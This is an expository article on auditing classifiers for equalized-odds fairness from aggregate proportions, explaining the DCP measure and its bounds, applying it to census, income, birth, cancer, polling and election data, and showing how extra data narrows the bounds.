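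Jumps also occur with real proportions. For the classifier that predicts high incomes for 11.20% of women and 35.11% of men, Sabato and Yom-Tov found only two solutions. Up to β = 0.78, the solution has a DCP of 3.27% and an error of 3.53%. From 0.79, it has a DCP of 2.07% and an error of 7.66%. They attribute the small number of solutions to the small number of groups, since each group adds a constraint.

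The frontier limits only how good a classifier can be. The classifier's actual DCP and error may both be far higher. In Sabato and Yom-Tov's census tests, the minimum DCP was often less than half the true value.

### More than two labels

With more labels, the classifier can give a wrong prediction in several ways, and the deviation has to account for all of them at once. Sabato and colleagues proved that the required share is the largest value of η over the predicted labels:

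**DCP = Σ_y min over B(y, ·) of Σ_g w_g · π_g(y) · max_z η(B(y, z), A_g(y, z))**

Suppose a classifier diagnoses heart attack patients from two equally large groups. It correctly diagnoses 70% of the patients in each group, but its mistakes differ between the groups.

| Patients with heart attacks | Predicted heart attack | Predicted stroke | Predicted anxiety attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 70% | 20% | 10% |
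| Group 2 | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Best baseline | 77.8% | 11.1% | 11.1% |

With the baseline in the last row, 10% of the patients in each group deviate, and the classifier predicts a stroke for all of those in group 1 and an anxiety attack for all of those in group 2. If we used group 1's row as the baseline, half of group 2's patients would have to deviate, which is 25% of the heart attack patients in both groups combined. Using group 2's row would also give 25%.

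The best baseline here differs from both groups' rows, so the short list of candidates that works for two labels is not enough. Sabato and colleagues know of no efficient method for calculating DCP exactly with three or more labels, even when the auditor has every confusion matrix, so they calculate a lower and an upper bound.

Merging predicted labels can never raise DCP, because any mixture that reproduces the detailed predictions also reproduces the merged ones. If the confusion matrices are known, the auditor can therefore find a lower bound by comparing each predicted label with all the others combined and solving that two-label problem exactly. The highest result for each true label is the bound to keep. In the example, comparing stroke with the other predicted labels shows that at least 5.6% of the heart attack patients deviate, while the true minimum is 10%.

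When only the proportions are known, Sabato and colleagues use just the diagonal entries, which record correct predictions. They minimize

Σ_y Σ_g w_g · π_g(y) · η(B(y, y), A_g(y, y))

over the baseline and all confusion matrices that fit the proportions. As their 2022 paper explains, this amounts to requiring only that the groups have the same rate of mistakes for each true label, whatever the mistakes are. It would miss the difference between the two groups of heart attack patients entirely, since the classifier is right about 70% of each.

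Sabato and colleagues find an upper bound on the smallest DCP that the proportions allow by using sequential linear programming, which replaces a difficult problem with a series of easier ones. The unknowns are the baseline matrix, every group's confusion matrix, and the share of people who deviate for each group and true label. With 50 states and three labels, there are 609 unknowns. The requirements that rows add up to 1 and that the matrices fit the proportions are already linear, so η is the only nonlinear part.

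The procedure starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

1. It replaces η with straight-line approximations that are accurate near the current guess.
2. It solves the resulting linear program, limiting how far each rate can move, because the approximations become less accurate with distance.
3. It moves toward the solution by an amount that lowers the actual DCP, and stops when the changes become very small.

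The graph of η has a sharp corner where a group's rate equals the baseline's, so a straight line fits it badly there. Good solutions often lie at these corners, so the procedure treats η as the larger of two smooth functions, 1 − b/a and 1 − (1 − b)/(1 − a), and approximates each separately. It also keeps all rates at least 0.00001 away from 0 and 1, where η can change too quickly for the solver.

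The procedure may stop at a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall. Apart from the small numerical adjustment, the proportions still allow that solution, so its DCP is an upper bound on the *minimum* DCP. The classifier's actual DCP may be higher. To show that a classifier violates equalized odds, the auditor needs the lower bound to be above zero. Sabato and colleagues advise caution when the two bounds are far apart.

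### DCP compared with differences and ratios

Researchers more often measure violations of equalized odds by subtracting one group's error rate from another's or by dividing one by the other. Sabato and colleagues object that differences are close to zero whenever a label is rare, even if one group's rate is many times the other's, and that ratios have no upper limit and become very large when the denominator is close to zero. Both measures also compare only two groups at a time, so comparing 50 states requires 1,225 pairs. DCP is a single number between 0 and 1 for any number of groups, on the same scale as error.

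The next table compares the three measures for the false positive rates of two groups with the same number of negatives. Here, DCP is the share of all negatives who deviate.

| False positive rates | Difference, in percentage points | Ratio | DCP among negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 50% | 10 | 1.25 | 8.3% |
| 10% and 20% | 10 | 2 | 5.6% |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 0.1 | 2 | 0.05% |
| 0.001% and 1% | 1.0 | 1,000 | 0.5% |

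DCP avoids the extreme values of the ratio, but for rare predictions it is about as small as the difference. In the third row, one rate is twice the other and DCP is only 0.05%, because the lower rate can serve as the baseline. The formula therefore does not support Sabato and Yom-Tov's claim that DCP would be high if a rare disease were twice as likely to be wrongly diagnosed in one group as in another. Unequal rates of missed diagnoses cannot produce a high DCP either, since people with the disease are a tiny share of the population. When Sabato and Yom-Tov compare classifiers for different cancers, they divide DCP by how common each cancer is. An auditor of any classifier for a rare condition should do the same.

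DCP also gives little weight to small groups. If a group is 1% of the population and the classifier treats everyone else alike, DCP is at most 1%, even if every prediction in that group is wrong. The largest difference in error rates between any two groups would reveal the problem.

DCP also doesn't show which group the classifier harms. The baseline is the treatment from which the fewest people deviate, which is not necessarily the better one. Suppose 90% of healthy people belong to a group with a false positive rate of 30%, and the other 10% belong to a group with a rate of 10%. The best baseline is the larger group's rate. DCP among healthy people is then 6.7%, and everyone who deviates belongs to the smaller group, which the classifier treats better. When the confusion matrices are unknown, the group error rates behind the minimum are also hypothetical. The insurer's minimum DCP of 1.25%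 comes from a solution in which it finds no diabetics in Alabama, but this isn't evidence that it actually misses them.

Finally, DCP measures departures only from equalized odds. A classifier with a DCP of zero can still violate demographic parity, which Sabato and Yom-Tov note would need its own measure and algorithm. Equal opportunity, a weaker standard that Hardt and colleagues proposed, would also need its own. It requires only equal true positive rates, so a lender who accepts it as the right standard could reasonably dismiss a high DCP that comes entirely from unequal false positive rates.

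## How the bounds perform on classifiers with known errors, and where they have been used

A classifier's actual DCP and error may be much higher than the minimums calculated from its proportions alone. To see how much higher, Sabato and colleagues trained classifiers on data that include each person's true label and compared the minimums with the actual values.

### Two-label classifiers compared across US states

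The largest test used records from the 1990 US Census. About 1.1 million of them give the state where the person worked, and Sabato and Yom-Tov used these states as the groups. For each of the other attributes, they set up problems that used the rest of the record to predict whether a person had a particular value of that attribute. They dropped problems in which more than 99% of people had the same label, which left 410. For each problem, they trained a linear classifier, which adds up weighted attributes, and a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions.

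The minimum DCP was a median of 48% of the actual DCP for the linear classifiers and 23% for the trees. It was at least 10% of the actual DCP for 97% of all the classifiers.

This ratio is the minimum DCP divided by the actual DCP, as Sabato and Yom-Tov describe it in their 2020 paper. The 2026 paper sometimes inverts it, which cannot be right, because the actual DCP is never below the minimum and the inverted ratio would be at least 100%.

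The minimum DCP falls below the actual DCP because some differences in treatment leave the proportions unchanged. Suppose a classifier correctly marks 80% of the positives and wrongly marks 20% of the negatives in every state but one. In the last state, where half the people are positive, it marks each person at random with probability 50%. It would also mark 50% of people there with the usual error rates, so the proportions are compatible with equalized odds and the minimum DCP is zero. But 37.5% of the people in that state are treated differently from the baseline. If the state has 2% of the population, the actual DCP is 0.75%.

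Sabato and Yom-Tov suggest that the trees did worse because they make decisions locally, which may make them inherently less fair. That could explain a higher actual DCP. It could explain why the minimum is a smaller share of the actual DCP only if most of the additional differences cancel out in the totals, and the experiment does not show whether they do.

The test was also easier than a real audit. The proportions and the actual DCP came from the same half of the records (the other half was used for training), so the proportions were exact and described the same people as the DCP. All 410 problems came from at most 123 attributes in a single dataset, so the medians may not hold for other datasets.

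### Income predictions with two dominant groups

The bounds were looser still in tests on the Adult dataset, a common benchmark in fairness research with records of more than 48,000 people. The tests used the income classifiers from the earlier examples. The plain classifier finds the nine most similar people in its training data and predicts their majority label. The weighted version predicts high incomes more often. For the plain classifier with sex as the attribute, the proportions are as follows.

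| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the population | 33.30% | 66.70% |
| Earn more than $50,000 | 10.88% | 29.98% |
| Predicted to earn more than $50,000 | 8.45% | 27.21% |

The classifier predicts too few high incomes in both groups. Its error is lowest if it makes no false positives and misses 22.3% of high-earning women and 9.2% of high-earning men. Weighting the two shortfalls by group size gives the minimum error, 2.66%. This solution also has the minimum DCP. If the men's rate is the baseline, 14.4% of high-earning women must deviate from it, and this 14.4% makes up 0.52% of the population.

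The actual classifier was wrong about 16.18% of people. Missed high earners outnumber false positives by 2.66% of the population, so the classifier missed high earners making up 9.42% of the population and wrongly labeled another 6.76% as high earners.

| Classifier | Groups | Minimum DCP | Actual DCP | Minimum error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | sex | 0.52% | 5.10% | 2.66% | 16.18% |
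| Plain | race | 0.27% | 4.79% | 2.66% | 16.18% |
| Weighted | sex | 2.07% | 7.49% | 3.53% | 17.33% |
| Weighted | race | 0.52% | 6.00% | 3.67% | 17.33% |

The proportions for two groups are usually compatible with equalized odds, or nearly so. Here, the minimum DCP is above zero only because equalized odds would require a shared false positive rate of −2.2%, slightly below the possible range. The weighted classifier has a higher minimum because its proportions are further from being compatible with equalized odds. Its prediction rates differ by 23.9 points between men and women, while the true rates differ by only 19.1.

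Race has five values in these data, but the extra groups hardly help, because white and black people make up 95% of the records and DCP gives little weight to small groups. The plain classifier predicts a high income for 7.41% of the people whose race is recorded as "other", though 18.52% have one. That gap adds less than 0.1 points to the minimum DCP because the group is only 0.83% of the population.

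For the plain classifier, the same solution minimizes both DCP and error, so changing the weight β makes no difference. Sabato and Yom-Tov observe that this is common when a classifier predicts too few positives in every group, or too many in every group. The solution with the lowest error then has only one type of mistake, so either the false positive rate or the false negative rate is zero in every group and adds nothing to DCP. The frontier is then a single point and gives no information about a trade-off between the two measures.

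### More than two labels

In their 2025 paper, Sabato and colleagues repeated the census test with classifiers that choose among three to nine labels. With this many labels, even the "actual" DCP is sometimes a range. The best-case DCP is the lowest value their search procedure found, which may be above the true minimum.

For seven of the 15 decision trees, the bounds narrowed the actual DCP to within 0.01 percentage points. The best case for these trees was between 20% and 72% of the actual value, with a median of 37%. The nine nearest-neighbour classifiers with three labels had best cases between 2.4% and 3.2% and actual DCPs of at least 5.2%.

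Another experiment used records of about 3.8 million US births in 2017 to predict the type of delivery from information available before labour. There were five types, including spontaneous and Cesarean. The classifiers were not very accurate, with error rates from 22% to 31%. The table gives the best-case DCP before each slash and the actual DCP after it, for four ways of grouping people.

| Grouped by | Decision tree | Nearest neighbour | Neural network |
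|---|---|---|---|
| Birth attendant | 0.75% / 1.91–2.08% | 0.74% / 1.80–1.82% | 0.15% / 1.03–1.04% |
| Father's race | 0.26% / 0.92–1.28% | 0.32% / 1.17–1.18% | 0.24% / 0.67% |
| Mother's race | 0.12% / 0.65–1.12% | 0.14% / 0.61–0.62% | 0.10% / 0.58% |
| Who paid | 0.05% / 1.74–1.89% | 0.59% / 1.73–1.75% | 0.13% / 1.21% |

When births were grouped by who paid, such as Medicare or a private insurer, the tree's actual DCP was at least 35 times its best case. The tree and the nearest-neighbour classifier were about equally close to equalized odds, but an auditor who compared only their best cases would conclude that the tree might be 12 times closer.

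These results are probably weak partly because there are five labels. With two labels, a third group can make the proportions conflict with equalized odds, but with five labels this kind of conflict requires at least six groups. With five groups or fewer, the proportions can conflict with equalized odds only if every solution contains a rate below 0 or above 1.

The search procedure can also fail in the other direction. In a 2022 version of the census test, Sabato and colleagues trained a six-label tree that misclassified only 0.77% of people. The tree's DCP could not exceed that error, but the procedure returned a best case of 3.20%. It had stopped at a solution whose DCP was more than four times that of the tree's actual confusion matrices, which also fit the proportions.

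### How tight the bounds are

In the census experiment, the minimum DCP was less than a quarter of the actual value for half the trees. Sabato and Yom-Tov describe the bounds as "usually relatively tight" for data with many sizeable groups, and they write in their abstract that the experiments confirm this. The two-label bounds are sharp, but that doesn't make the minimum close to the actual value, which is what the census experiment tests. The 2020 paper's wording, that the bound is often "within a reasonable factor" of the truth, fits the results better.

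The bounds were tighter with 50 states than with two sexes, as the theory predicts. But even with many groups, an auditor cannot estimate the true value by multiplying the minimum by a fixed factor such as two or four. The ratio of the minimum to the true value varied from less than 10% to far more than the median, and the proportions don't show where a particular classifier falls in that range. A low minimum is therefore not evidence of equal treatment, although a high one is strong evidence of unequal treatment if the proportions are accurate.

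In 2020, Sabato and Yom-Tov called finding a useful upper limit on the actual value an open problem, since even a perfect classifier usually has proportions that a very inaccurate one could also have.

### Applications without individual labels

Sabato and colleagues have also applied the method where nobody has individuals' true labels, so there is no actual DCP for comparison. Other recent audit methods need different data. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), the auditor repeatedly queries the deployed classifier, trying to reach a reliable decision with as few queries as possible. *P2NIA* (2025), also about outside audits of classifiers, calls access to true labels a strong assumption. The four studies below need neither queries nor individual labels, but only the first has a classifier that actually labelled people.

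| Study | True proportions | Predicted proportions | What makes the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer searches | cancer rates in each US state | share of search users marked as ill | a rule applied to each user |
| US polls, 2016 | Democratic vote in each state | Democratic vote in the poll | an imagined classifier behind the poll |
| Cancer deaths | deaths in each state | deaths expected from diagnoses | an invented lottery |
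| UK elections, 1918–2019 | party votes in each region | party votes at the previous election | an invented rule that nobody changes party |

### Cancer patients identified from search queries

Sabato and Yom-Tov wanted to find possible participants for an anonymous patient study among US Bing users. Their rule marked a user as having a cancer if, in the first half of 2019, the user made a query containing "I have" or "diagnosed with" followed by the cancer's name. It excluded queries that contained phrases such as "do I have" or mentioned a relative or a pet. They used official incidence rates for 18 cancers in each state as the true proportions.

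They dropped eight cancers because the rule marked more than twice as many people as the official rate implies, or fewer than half as many. Dropping a cancer is easy to justify when the rule marks too many people, because the false positives alone outnumber the patients and marking nobody would produce fewer errors. The decision is less clear when the rule marks too few, since a rule that finds a tenth of the patients and marks nobody else would be very useful for recruiting them.

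For the remaining ten cancers, they calculated the frontier between DCP and error and divided both by how common the cancer is. On this scale, a classifier that predicts nobody has the cancer gets a DCP of zero and an error of 100%.

| Cancer | What is assumed | What follows, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Breast | nothing | DCP is at least 12% |
| Stomach | nothing | DCP is at least 35% |
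| Thyroid | DCP is at most 18% | error is at least 35% |
| Bladder | DCP is at most 18% | error is at least 23% |
| Thyroid | error is at most 35% | DCP is at least 18% |
| Skin | error is at most 35% | DCP is at least 28% |

The last four figures come from the shortcut of reading values off the frontier solutions. As the Left and Right example showed, this can overstate the minimum, so the true limits may be lower.

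Sabato and Yom-Tov concluded that the lung cancer classifier was the most promising for further study and that many of the others were certain to perform poorly. The second conclusion follows if the proportions are right. The first is a reasonable way to choose what to study next, but it is not evidence that the lung cancer classifier works, because its low frontier means only that the number of people it marks in each state is close to what the official rates imply. The minimum is a lower limit, although the paper's discussion calls it "a direct measure of this unfairness" toward users in particular states. It also does not identify the states where the classifier misses more patients.

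The true and predicted proportions may also describe different people. Incidence rates count new diagnoses among all residents, while the rule marks Bing users who write that they have cancer, regardless of when they were diagnosed. With such a mismatch, even the conclusion that a classifier performs poorly may be wrong. The 2020 paper describes a looser rule that counted any mention of the cancer, and an adjustment for the share of search-engine users in each state.

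Sabato and Yom-Tov also compared DCP with the cost of care for nine of the cancers, using the DCP of the lowest-error solution as a rough indication of the actual DCP. It tended to be higher for cancers that cost more to treat, with a correlation of 0.50. They call this correlation strong and suggest that awareness and treatment may differ more between states when care is expensive. But with only nine cancers, the usual 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.25 to 0.87, so it could easily be due to chance. The DCP values are also hypothetical, since they assume that each classifier makes as few errors as its proportions allow.

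### Polls before the 2016 US election

In the second study, the true label was whether someone voted for the Democratic presidential candidate. Sabato and Yom-Tov took ten polls that gave a forecast for each state, treated each forecast as the output of an unknown classifier, and compared the polls' frontiers. Later polls tended to do better. Two polls from November 6 could not be ranked. One had the lower minimum error at higher levels of DCP, but its DCP could not go below a certain point, which is 5% in the 2026 paper and about 2% in the 2020 paper. The other poll's DCP could go lower. Both papers suggest that the method of the poll with the limit may have been more biased.

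That does not follow. A poll normally estimates the share of voters who support a candidate without assigning a prediction to every voter in the state, so there may be no confusion matrix to learn about. Chance can also produce the same pattern. An unbiased poll of 600 people in each closely divided state would miss the result by about 1.6 points on average, and these random misses would generally not fit one set of error rates across 50 states.

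The minimum error is easier to interpret because it is the average gap between the forecast and the result, weighted by each state's population, which is an ordinary measure of a poll's accuracy. The gap in each state shows directly where a poll went wrong. DCP adds a measure of how well a single pattern of mistakes could explain all the gaps, but it does not establish whether that pattern caused them.

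### Cancer deaths by state

The third study uses a hypothetical classifier rather than a real prediction system. For each of ten cancers, Sabato and Yom-Tov divided the number of deaths in the country by the number of diagnoses. Their classifier predicts death with this probability for every diagnosed person, regardless of state. They interpret a high DCP as a sign that many patients have an unusual form of the disease or receive different treatment, and a high error as a sign that death rates differ between states, perhaps because access to care differs.

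However, the minimum error on the frontier measures how far the states' death tolls depart from the national ratio of deaths to diagnoses, not how well the imagined classifier performs. Suppose a fifth of patients die and the classifier predicts death for a random fifth. It misses 80% of the deaths and wrongly predicts death for an equal number of patients, so its errors total 1.6 times the number of deaths. Yet if every state had the same ratio of deaths to diagnoses, the minimum error would be zero, because the predicted and actual totals would match in every state. Comparing states this way is useful, but it requires no classifier, and differences in patients' ages or in how early doctors find the disease could explain the result as well as differences in treatment.

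Across the ten cancers, the DCP of the solution with the lowest error correlated at 0.79 with the five-year survival rate. Sabato and Yom-Tov speculate that good treatment makes more difference for cancers that people often survive. This correlation is less likely than the one with cost to be a coincidence, but its 95% interval is wide, from about 0.32 to 0.95. Random variation in deaths could also explain it. When a cancer kills few people, the number of deaths in a small state varies more by chance, relative to its average, and dividing DCP by the death rate magnifies that variation.

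### UK elections from 1918 to 2019

For the UK, Sabato and colleagues imagined a classifier that predicts everyone will vote for the same party as in the previous general election. The groups were the country's regions, which numbered 11 to 13 depending on the year. A high minimum DCP would mean that voters changed parties in different ways in different regions. If a tenth of Conservative voters in every region switched to Labour and nobody else changed parties, the minimum DCP would be zero, even if the national result changed a lot.

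The best-case values ranged from 1.32% in 1970 to 8.57% in 1923. They stayed below 2.5% in the four elections from 1959 to 1970 and lay between 4.0% and 5.5% from 1997 onward. They spiked from 2.69% in February 1974 to 6.28% in October. Sabato and colleagues point out that it was unusual to hold two elections in one year and that the second led to significant political change.

These values come from the search procedure that overshot on the six-label tree. According to Sabato and colleagues' 2022 paper, a small value is conclusive, because it shows that the proportions cannot prove any greater departure from equalized odds, while a large value is only a preliminary indication. The low figures for the 1960s are therefore more reliable than the spike in 1974, which might shrink if the procedure started from a different guess. The comparison between periods also depends on ignoring people who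 died, came of age or moved between elections.

Comparing the minimum DCP with the minimum error can catch some of these overestimates. The minimum DCP can never exceed the minimum error, so if the procedure returns a higher value for it, the procedure has missed a better solution. The published election results do not include this comparison. Neither do the results of a similar exercise on education levels in US states, where the best-case values stayed between 2.2% and 2.9% from one decade to the next.

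## Narrowing the bounds with additional information

An auditor needs more data or an assumption about the classifier to narrow the bounds. With two labels, each group has only one unknown, so one suitable additional number per group determines that group's error rates exactly.

### One more number for each group

Most standard performance measures depend on t_g, the share of the group that is both truly positive and predicted positive. If the owner publishes any one of these for a group, the auditor can solve for t_g and fill in the whole confusion matrix.

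| Published for group g | Joint positive share, t_g |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, a_g (the share of correct predictions) | (π_g + p_g + a_g − 1) / 2 |
| True positive rate | π_g · TPR_g |
| False positive rate | p_g − (1 − π_g) · FPR_g |
| Precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct) | p_g · precision_g |

Suppose the owner reports a precision of 50% in Left, where 30% of people are truly positive and the classifier marks 50% as positive. Then t is 0.5 × 50% = 25%. In every 100 people, the classifier finds 25 of the 30 positives and wrongly marks 25 of the 70 negatives, so its true positive rate is 83.3%, its false positive rate is 35.7% and its error is 30%.

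A second figure for the same group only serves as a check on the first. If Left's precision is 50%, its accuracy must be 70%. Even a single figure can fail a check. For example, 85% accuracy is impossible in Left, where the error is at least 20%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) describes a method that also allows for rounding. It lists every confusion matrix with the right numbers of positives and negatives, then keeps those that reproduce all the reported scores to the published number of decimal places. If none remains, the scores can't all come from one confusion matrix.

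Rounding also affects which figure to request. If accuracy is rounded to the nearest whole percent, t is uncertain by up to a quarter of a percentage point either way, which hardly matters in Left. But if a disease affects 0.1% of a group and the classifier marks 0.1% of the group as having it, accuracy is at least 99.8% whether the classifier finds every patient or none, so the owner would report 100% in both cases. The true positive rate or the precision would distinguish them.

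With more than two labels, one number per group does not determine all the unknowns. For three labels, accuracy fixes the error but leaves three of the four unknowns free. Even knowing the true positive rate for every label leaves one free, because these rates don't fully determine which wrong labels people received.

### One figure for the whole population

Owners more often publish a single accuracy figure for everyone. This adds one equation:

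**Σ_g w_g · t_g = ½ · [Σ_g w_g · (π_g + p_g) − total error]**

Knowing the classifier's overall error rate adds one equation, which leaves G − 1 unknowns for G groups. An audit of 50 states would still have 49 unknowns. The overall true positive rate or the overall precision would give the same equation, so an auditor who has one of these three rates learns nothing more from the other two.

The equation can still narrow the range for each group. The total error exceeds its minimum by a known amount, and at worst all of this excess falls in one group. Hence

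error in group g ≤ |π_g − p_g| + (total error − minimum total error) / w_g

If the total error across Left and Right is 30%, which is 20 points above the minimum, then Left's error is at most 20% + 20%/0.5 = 60%, down from 80%, and Right's is at most 40%, down from 60%. A total error of 12% would put Left between 20% and 24% and Right between 0% and 4%. But for a group that makes up 1% of the population, an excess of even one point is too large to narrow the bounds.

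The plain income classifier of Sabato and Yom-Tov, which was wrong about 16.18% of people, illustrates this with real proportions.

| | Proportions only | With the overall error |
|---|---|---|
| Error, women | 2.4% to 19.3% | 2.4% to 19.3% |
| Error, men | 2.8% to 57.2% | 14.6% to 23.0% |
| True positive rate, women | 0% to 77.7% | 0% to 77.7% |
| True positive rate, men | 0% to 90.8% | 57.0% to 71.0% |

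The overall figure considerably narrows the range of possible error for men, the larger group, but doesn't narrow it for women. Because the two ranges overlap, the auditor still can't tell which group has the higher error.

An overall figure can also rule out equalized odds, which in Left and Right requires a total error of exactly 25%.

### Finer groups

If half of a group is truly positive and the classifier marks half of it positive, the classifier's error could be anything from 0% to 100%. Now suppose half the group is older people and half is younger people, and that the true-positive-label and predicted-positive proportions are both 90% among the older people and both 10% among the younger. The error in each half is then at most 20%, so the error in the whole group is too.

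A short calculation proves the earlier claim that splitting a group never widens the bounds.

*Proof.* Let subgroup s make up a share v_s of the group, so that π = Σ v_s π_s and p = Σ v_s p_s. Differences of opposite sign partly cancel when we add them, so

|π − p| = |Σ v_s (π_s − p_s)| ≤ Σ v_s |π_s − p_s|

The right-hand side is the minimum error after the split, so the split cannot lower the minimum. For the maximum, each subgroup's error is at most π_s + p_s and at most 2 − π_s − p_s. The average of the smaller of these two limits over the subgroups is at most π + p and at most 2 − π − p, so the split cannot raise the maximum.

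The result also holds for any number of labels and any quantity that depends on the group's table. Tables that fit the subgroup totals add up to a table that fits the group totals, so every value possible after the split was possible before it.

The proof also shows that splitting raises the minimum error only if the classifier marks too many people as positive in some subgroups and too few in others, as in Alabama and Colorado. Splitting lowers the maximum error only if π_s + p_s is above 1 in some subgroups and below 1 in others. In an audit of a diabetes classifier, splitting by age will probably not lower the maximum, because even among older people the two proportions are unlikely to add up to more than 100%.

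Characteristics that strongly predict the true label or the classifier's output narrow the bounds most. If the classifier always gives the same output for the same inputs, and the auditor could split people by all of those inputs, p_s would be 0 or 1 in every subgroup. The true-label proportions would then determine the error exactly.

### Two studies with very different bounds

*Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Byun, Sam and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to study what share of the patients who would have died without Paxlovid, a Covid-19 drug, received it, and whether this share differed by race. The share is a true positive rate if "would die untreated" is the true label and "received the drug" is a positive prediction. Nobody can observe whether a treated patient would have died without the drug.

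If 30 of 100 patients would die untreated and doctors treat 30 patients, the share of those who would die that doctors treat could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Patient characteristics can narrow this range. Suppose 30 of the 100 patients are elderly, 27 of them would die untreated, and doctors treat 27 of them. Only three elderly patients go untreated, so doctors must treat at least 24 of the 27 who would die. If three of the other 70 patients would die untreated and doctors treat three, there may be no overlap between those two groups. Doctors therefore treat at least 24 of the 30 patients who would die, or 80%.

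Byun and colleagues estimated the risk of death from a period before the drug was available and the treatment rates from a later period. They computed the two-label bounds for each combination of recorded characteristics and averaged them. This requires three assumptions:

- Outcomes before the drug was available show what happens without it.
- Within each racial group, the patients who would die untreated have the same mix of recorded characteristics in both periods.
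- Patients with the same recorded characteristics have the same risk of dying untreated in both periods.

The third assumption would fail if the virus became less deadly between the periods. But the method needs no assumption about unobserved confounders, which are unrecorded factors that influence both treatment and the risk of death, such as how ill a patient looks to the doctor.

The data covered 18.4 million patients, 7.1 million of them with confirmed Covid-19, from 76 centres across the United States. The analysis used outpatients eligible for the drug. Byun and colleagues report a clear difference between racial groups only after adding a limit on confounding. They assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the chance of treatment for those who would survive untreated, divided by the chance for those who would die untreated, lies between 1/γ and γ. A γ of 1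 means that unrecorded factors make no difference.

The range for Black patients was entirely below the range for white patients for γ up to about 1.12, and below the range for Asian patients for γ up to about 1.2. Having diabetes changed a patient's predicted chance of treatment by a factor of at most 1.09. So an unrecorded factor as influential as diabetes could not explain the differences, but a somewhat stronger one could.

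The limit on γ does not suit most audits of classifiers. A γ near 1 would mean that the classifier marks positives and negatives in the same subgroup at almost the same rate, so the auditor would be assuming that the classifier has little skill beyond what the subgroups capture.

Moon obtained much wider bounds from Rhode Island's 2019 exam results for grades 3 to 8, after combining the school districts into four counties to make the calculation feasible. Moon estimated the gap in pass rates between white students and other students who matched them on whether they were economically disadvantaged and whether they were still learning English. The gap in maths could be anywhere from −97.4 to +89.7 percentage points for students who were neither disadvantaged nor learning English, and anywhere from −100 to +100 for the other three groups.

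The first range narrowed only to between −90.9 and +89.7 points under the assumption that disadvantaged students pass less often than similar students who are not disadvantaged. No set of pass rates fitted the data under the assumption that students of the same kind pass at the same rate in every county, so that assumption could not narrow the bounds.

Byun and colleagues had individual records that listed all of a patient's characteristics, whereas Moon had only separate totals for each characteristic. An auditor should therefore ask for proportions by age and sex combined, because separate tables for age and sex would not show how many older women the classifier marked.

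### Assuming the classifier is no worse than chance

Even without more data, an auditor may be willing to assume that in every group the classifier marks positives at least as often as negatives, so that TPR_g ≥ FPR_g. In terms of t_g, this is

t_g / π_g ≥ (p_g − t_g) / (1 − π_g)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in t_g gives

**t_g ≥ π_g · p_g, and so error in group g ≤ π_g + p_g − 2π_g p_g**

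Under this assumption, the maximum error in a group becomes the expected error of labeling the same share of people positive at random. The true positive rate must be at least p_g, the share predicted positive, and the false positive rate must be at most p_g. The minimum error doesn't change.

| Truly positive / predicted positive | Maximum error, before and after | Minimum true positive rate, before and after |
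|---|---|---|
| 30% / 50% (Left) | 80% → 50% | 0% → 50% |
| 70% / 70% (Right) | 60% → 42% | 57.1% → 70% |
| 15.1% / 15.1% | 30.2% → 25.6% | 0% → 15.1% |
| 2% / 2% | 4% → 3.9% | 0% → 2% |

For Left and Right together, the maximum total error falls from 70% to 46%. For rare conditions, the assumption lowers the maximum only slightly, because a lottery's error is already close to it.

The assumption is mild for a tested classifier, but it has to hold in each group separately. A classifier could do well overall but worse than chance in a small group, for instance because it relies on a symptom that has a different cause there. The proportions aren't enough to detect this, because predictions made at random, independently of the true labels, could produce any of the same proportions.

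Assuming that t_g *equals* π_g · p_g would be much riskier. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) gives an example from a 2019 survey of US adults. The shares with credit-card debt and with a car loan imply that between 0% and 40.6% had both. Wu and Xiao split people by whether they held investments outside retirement accounts and assumed that the two debts were unrelated within each group, which gave an overlap of 21.2%. The true figure was 28.0%, so 21.2% would have been correct as a lower limit but was almost seven points too low as an estimate.

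### A small labelled sample

If the auditor can get both the true label and the prediction for each person in a random sample of a group, the known proportions make the sample more informative. Suppose a sample of 200 people from Left gives these counts.

| Sample of 200 | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Truly negative | 50 | 90 | 140 |
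| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The totals match the known proportions, 30% and 50%, so the estimate of t is simply 50/200 = 25%. When both proportions are known, the standard error of the best estimate from n people is approximately

**1 / √(n · [1/t + 1/(π − t) + 1/(p − t) + 1/(1 − π − p + t)])**

The fractions in the brackets are 1/0.25, 1/0.05, 1/0.25 and 1/0.45, which add up to 30.2. The standard error is therefore 1/√(200 × 30.2) = 1.29 percentage points. The 95% interval for t is 25% plus or minus 1.96 × 1.29, or 22.5% to 27.5%. Substituting these values into π + p − 2t gives an error between 25% and 35%.

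| 95% interval for Left | Sample alone | Sample and known proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.6% to 36.4% | 25.0% to 35.0% |
| True positive rate | 73.9% to 92.8% | 74.9% to 91.7% |
| False positive rate | 27.8% to 43.7% | 32.1% to 39.3% |

Without the proportions, the auditor would need about 317 people to estimate the error this precisely. The interval for the false positive rate is less than half as wide as before, but the interval for the true positive rate is barely narrower.

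A real sample's totals will usually differ from the known proportions, so the auditor has to adjust the table. *Parallel Optimization* (2026) describes this task for population tables in general. One way is to rescale the rows to match the true-label proportions, then the columns to match the predicted-label proportions, and repeat until both match. For example, suppose the four counts, in the same order, are 56, 10, 48 and 86. Positives make up 33% of this sample instead of 30%, and positive predictions 52% instead of 50%. Substituting the unadjusted share, t = 28%, into the error formula would give an error of 24%. After adjustment, t is 25.4% and the error is 29.3%.

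These intervals are approximations that fail when a cell contains only a few people. Bootstrap intervals, which are computed by resampling the data, are also unreliable for extremely small samples, according to *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025).

For rare conditions, it is better to sample only people the classifier marked. If 2% of a group has a disease and the classifier marks 2%, a random sample of 100 people from the group would contain about two patients. If the auditor instead tests 100 of the people marked and 60 have the disease, the precision is 60%, with a 95% interval of about 50% to 70%. Because p and π are both 2%, the true positive rate equals the precision, so the auditor can estimate the share of patients the classifier misses without testing anyone it did not mark.

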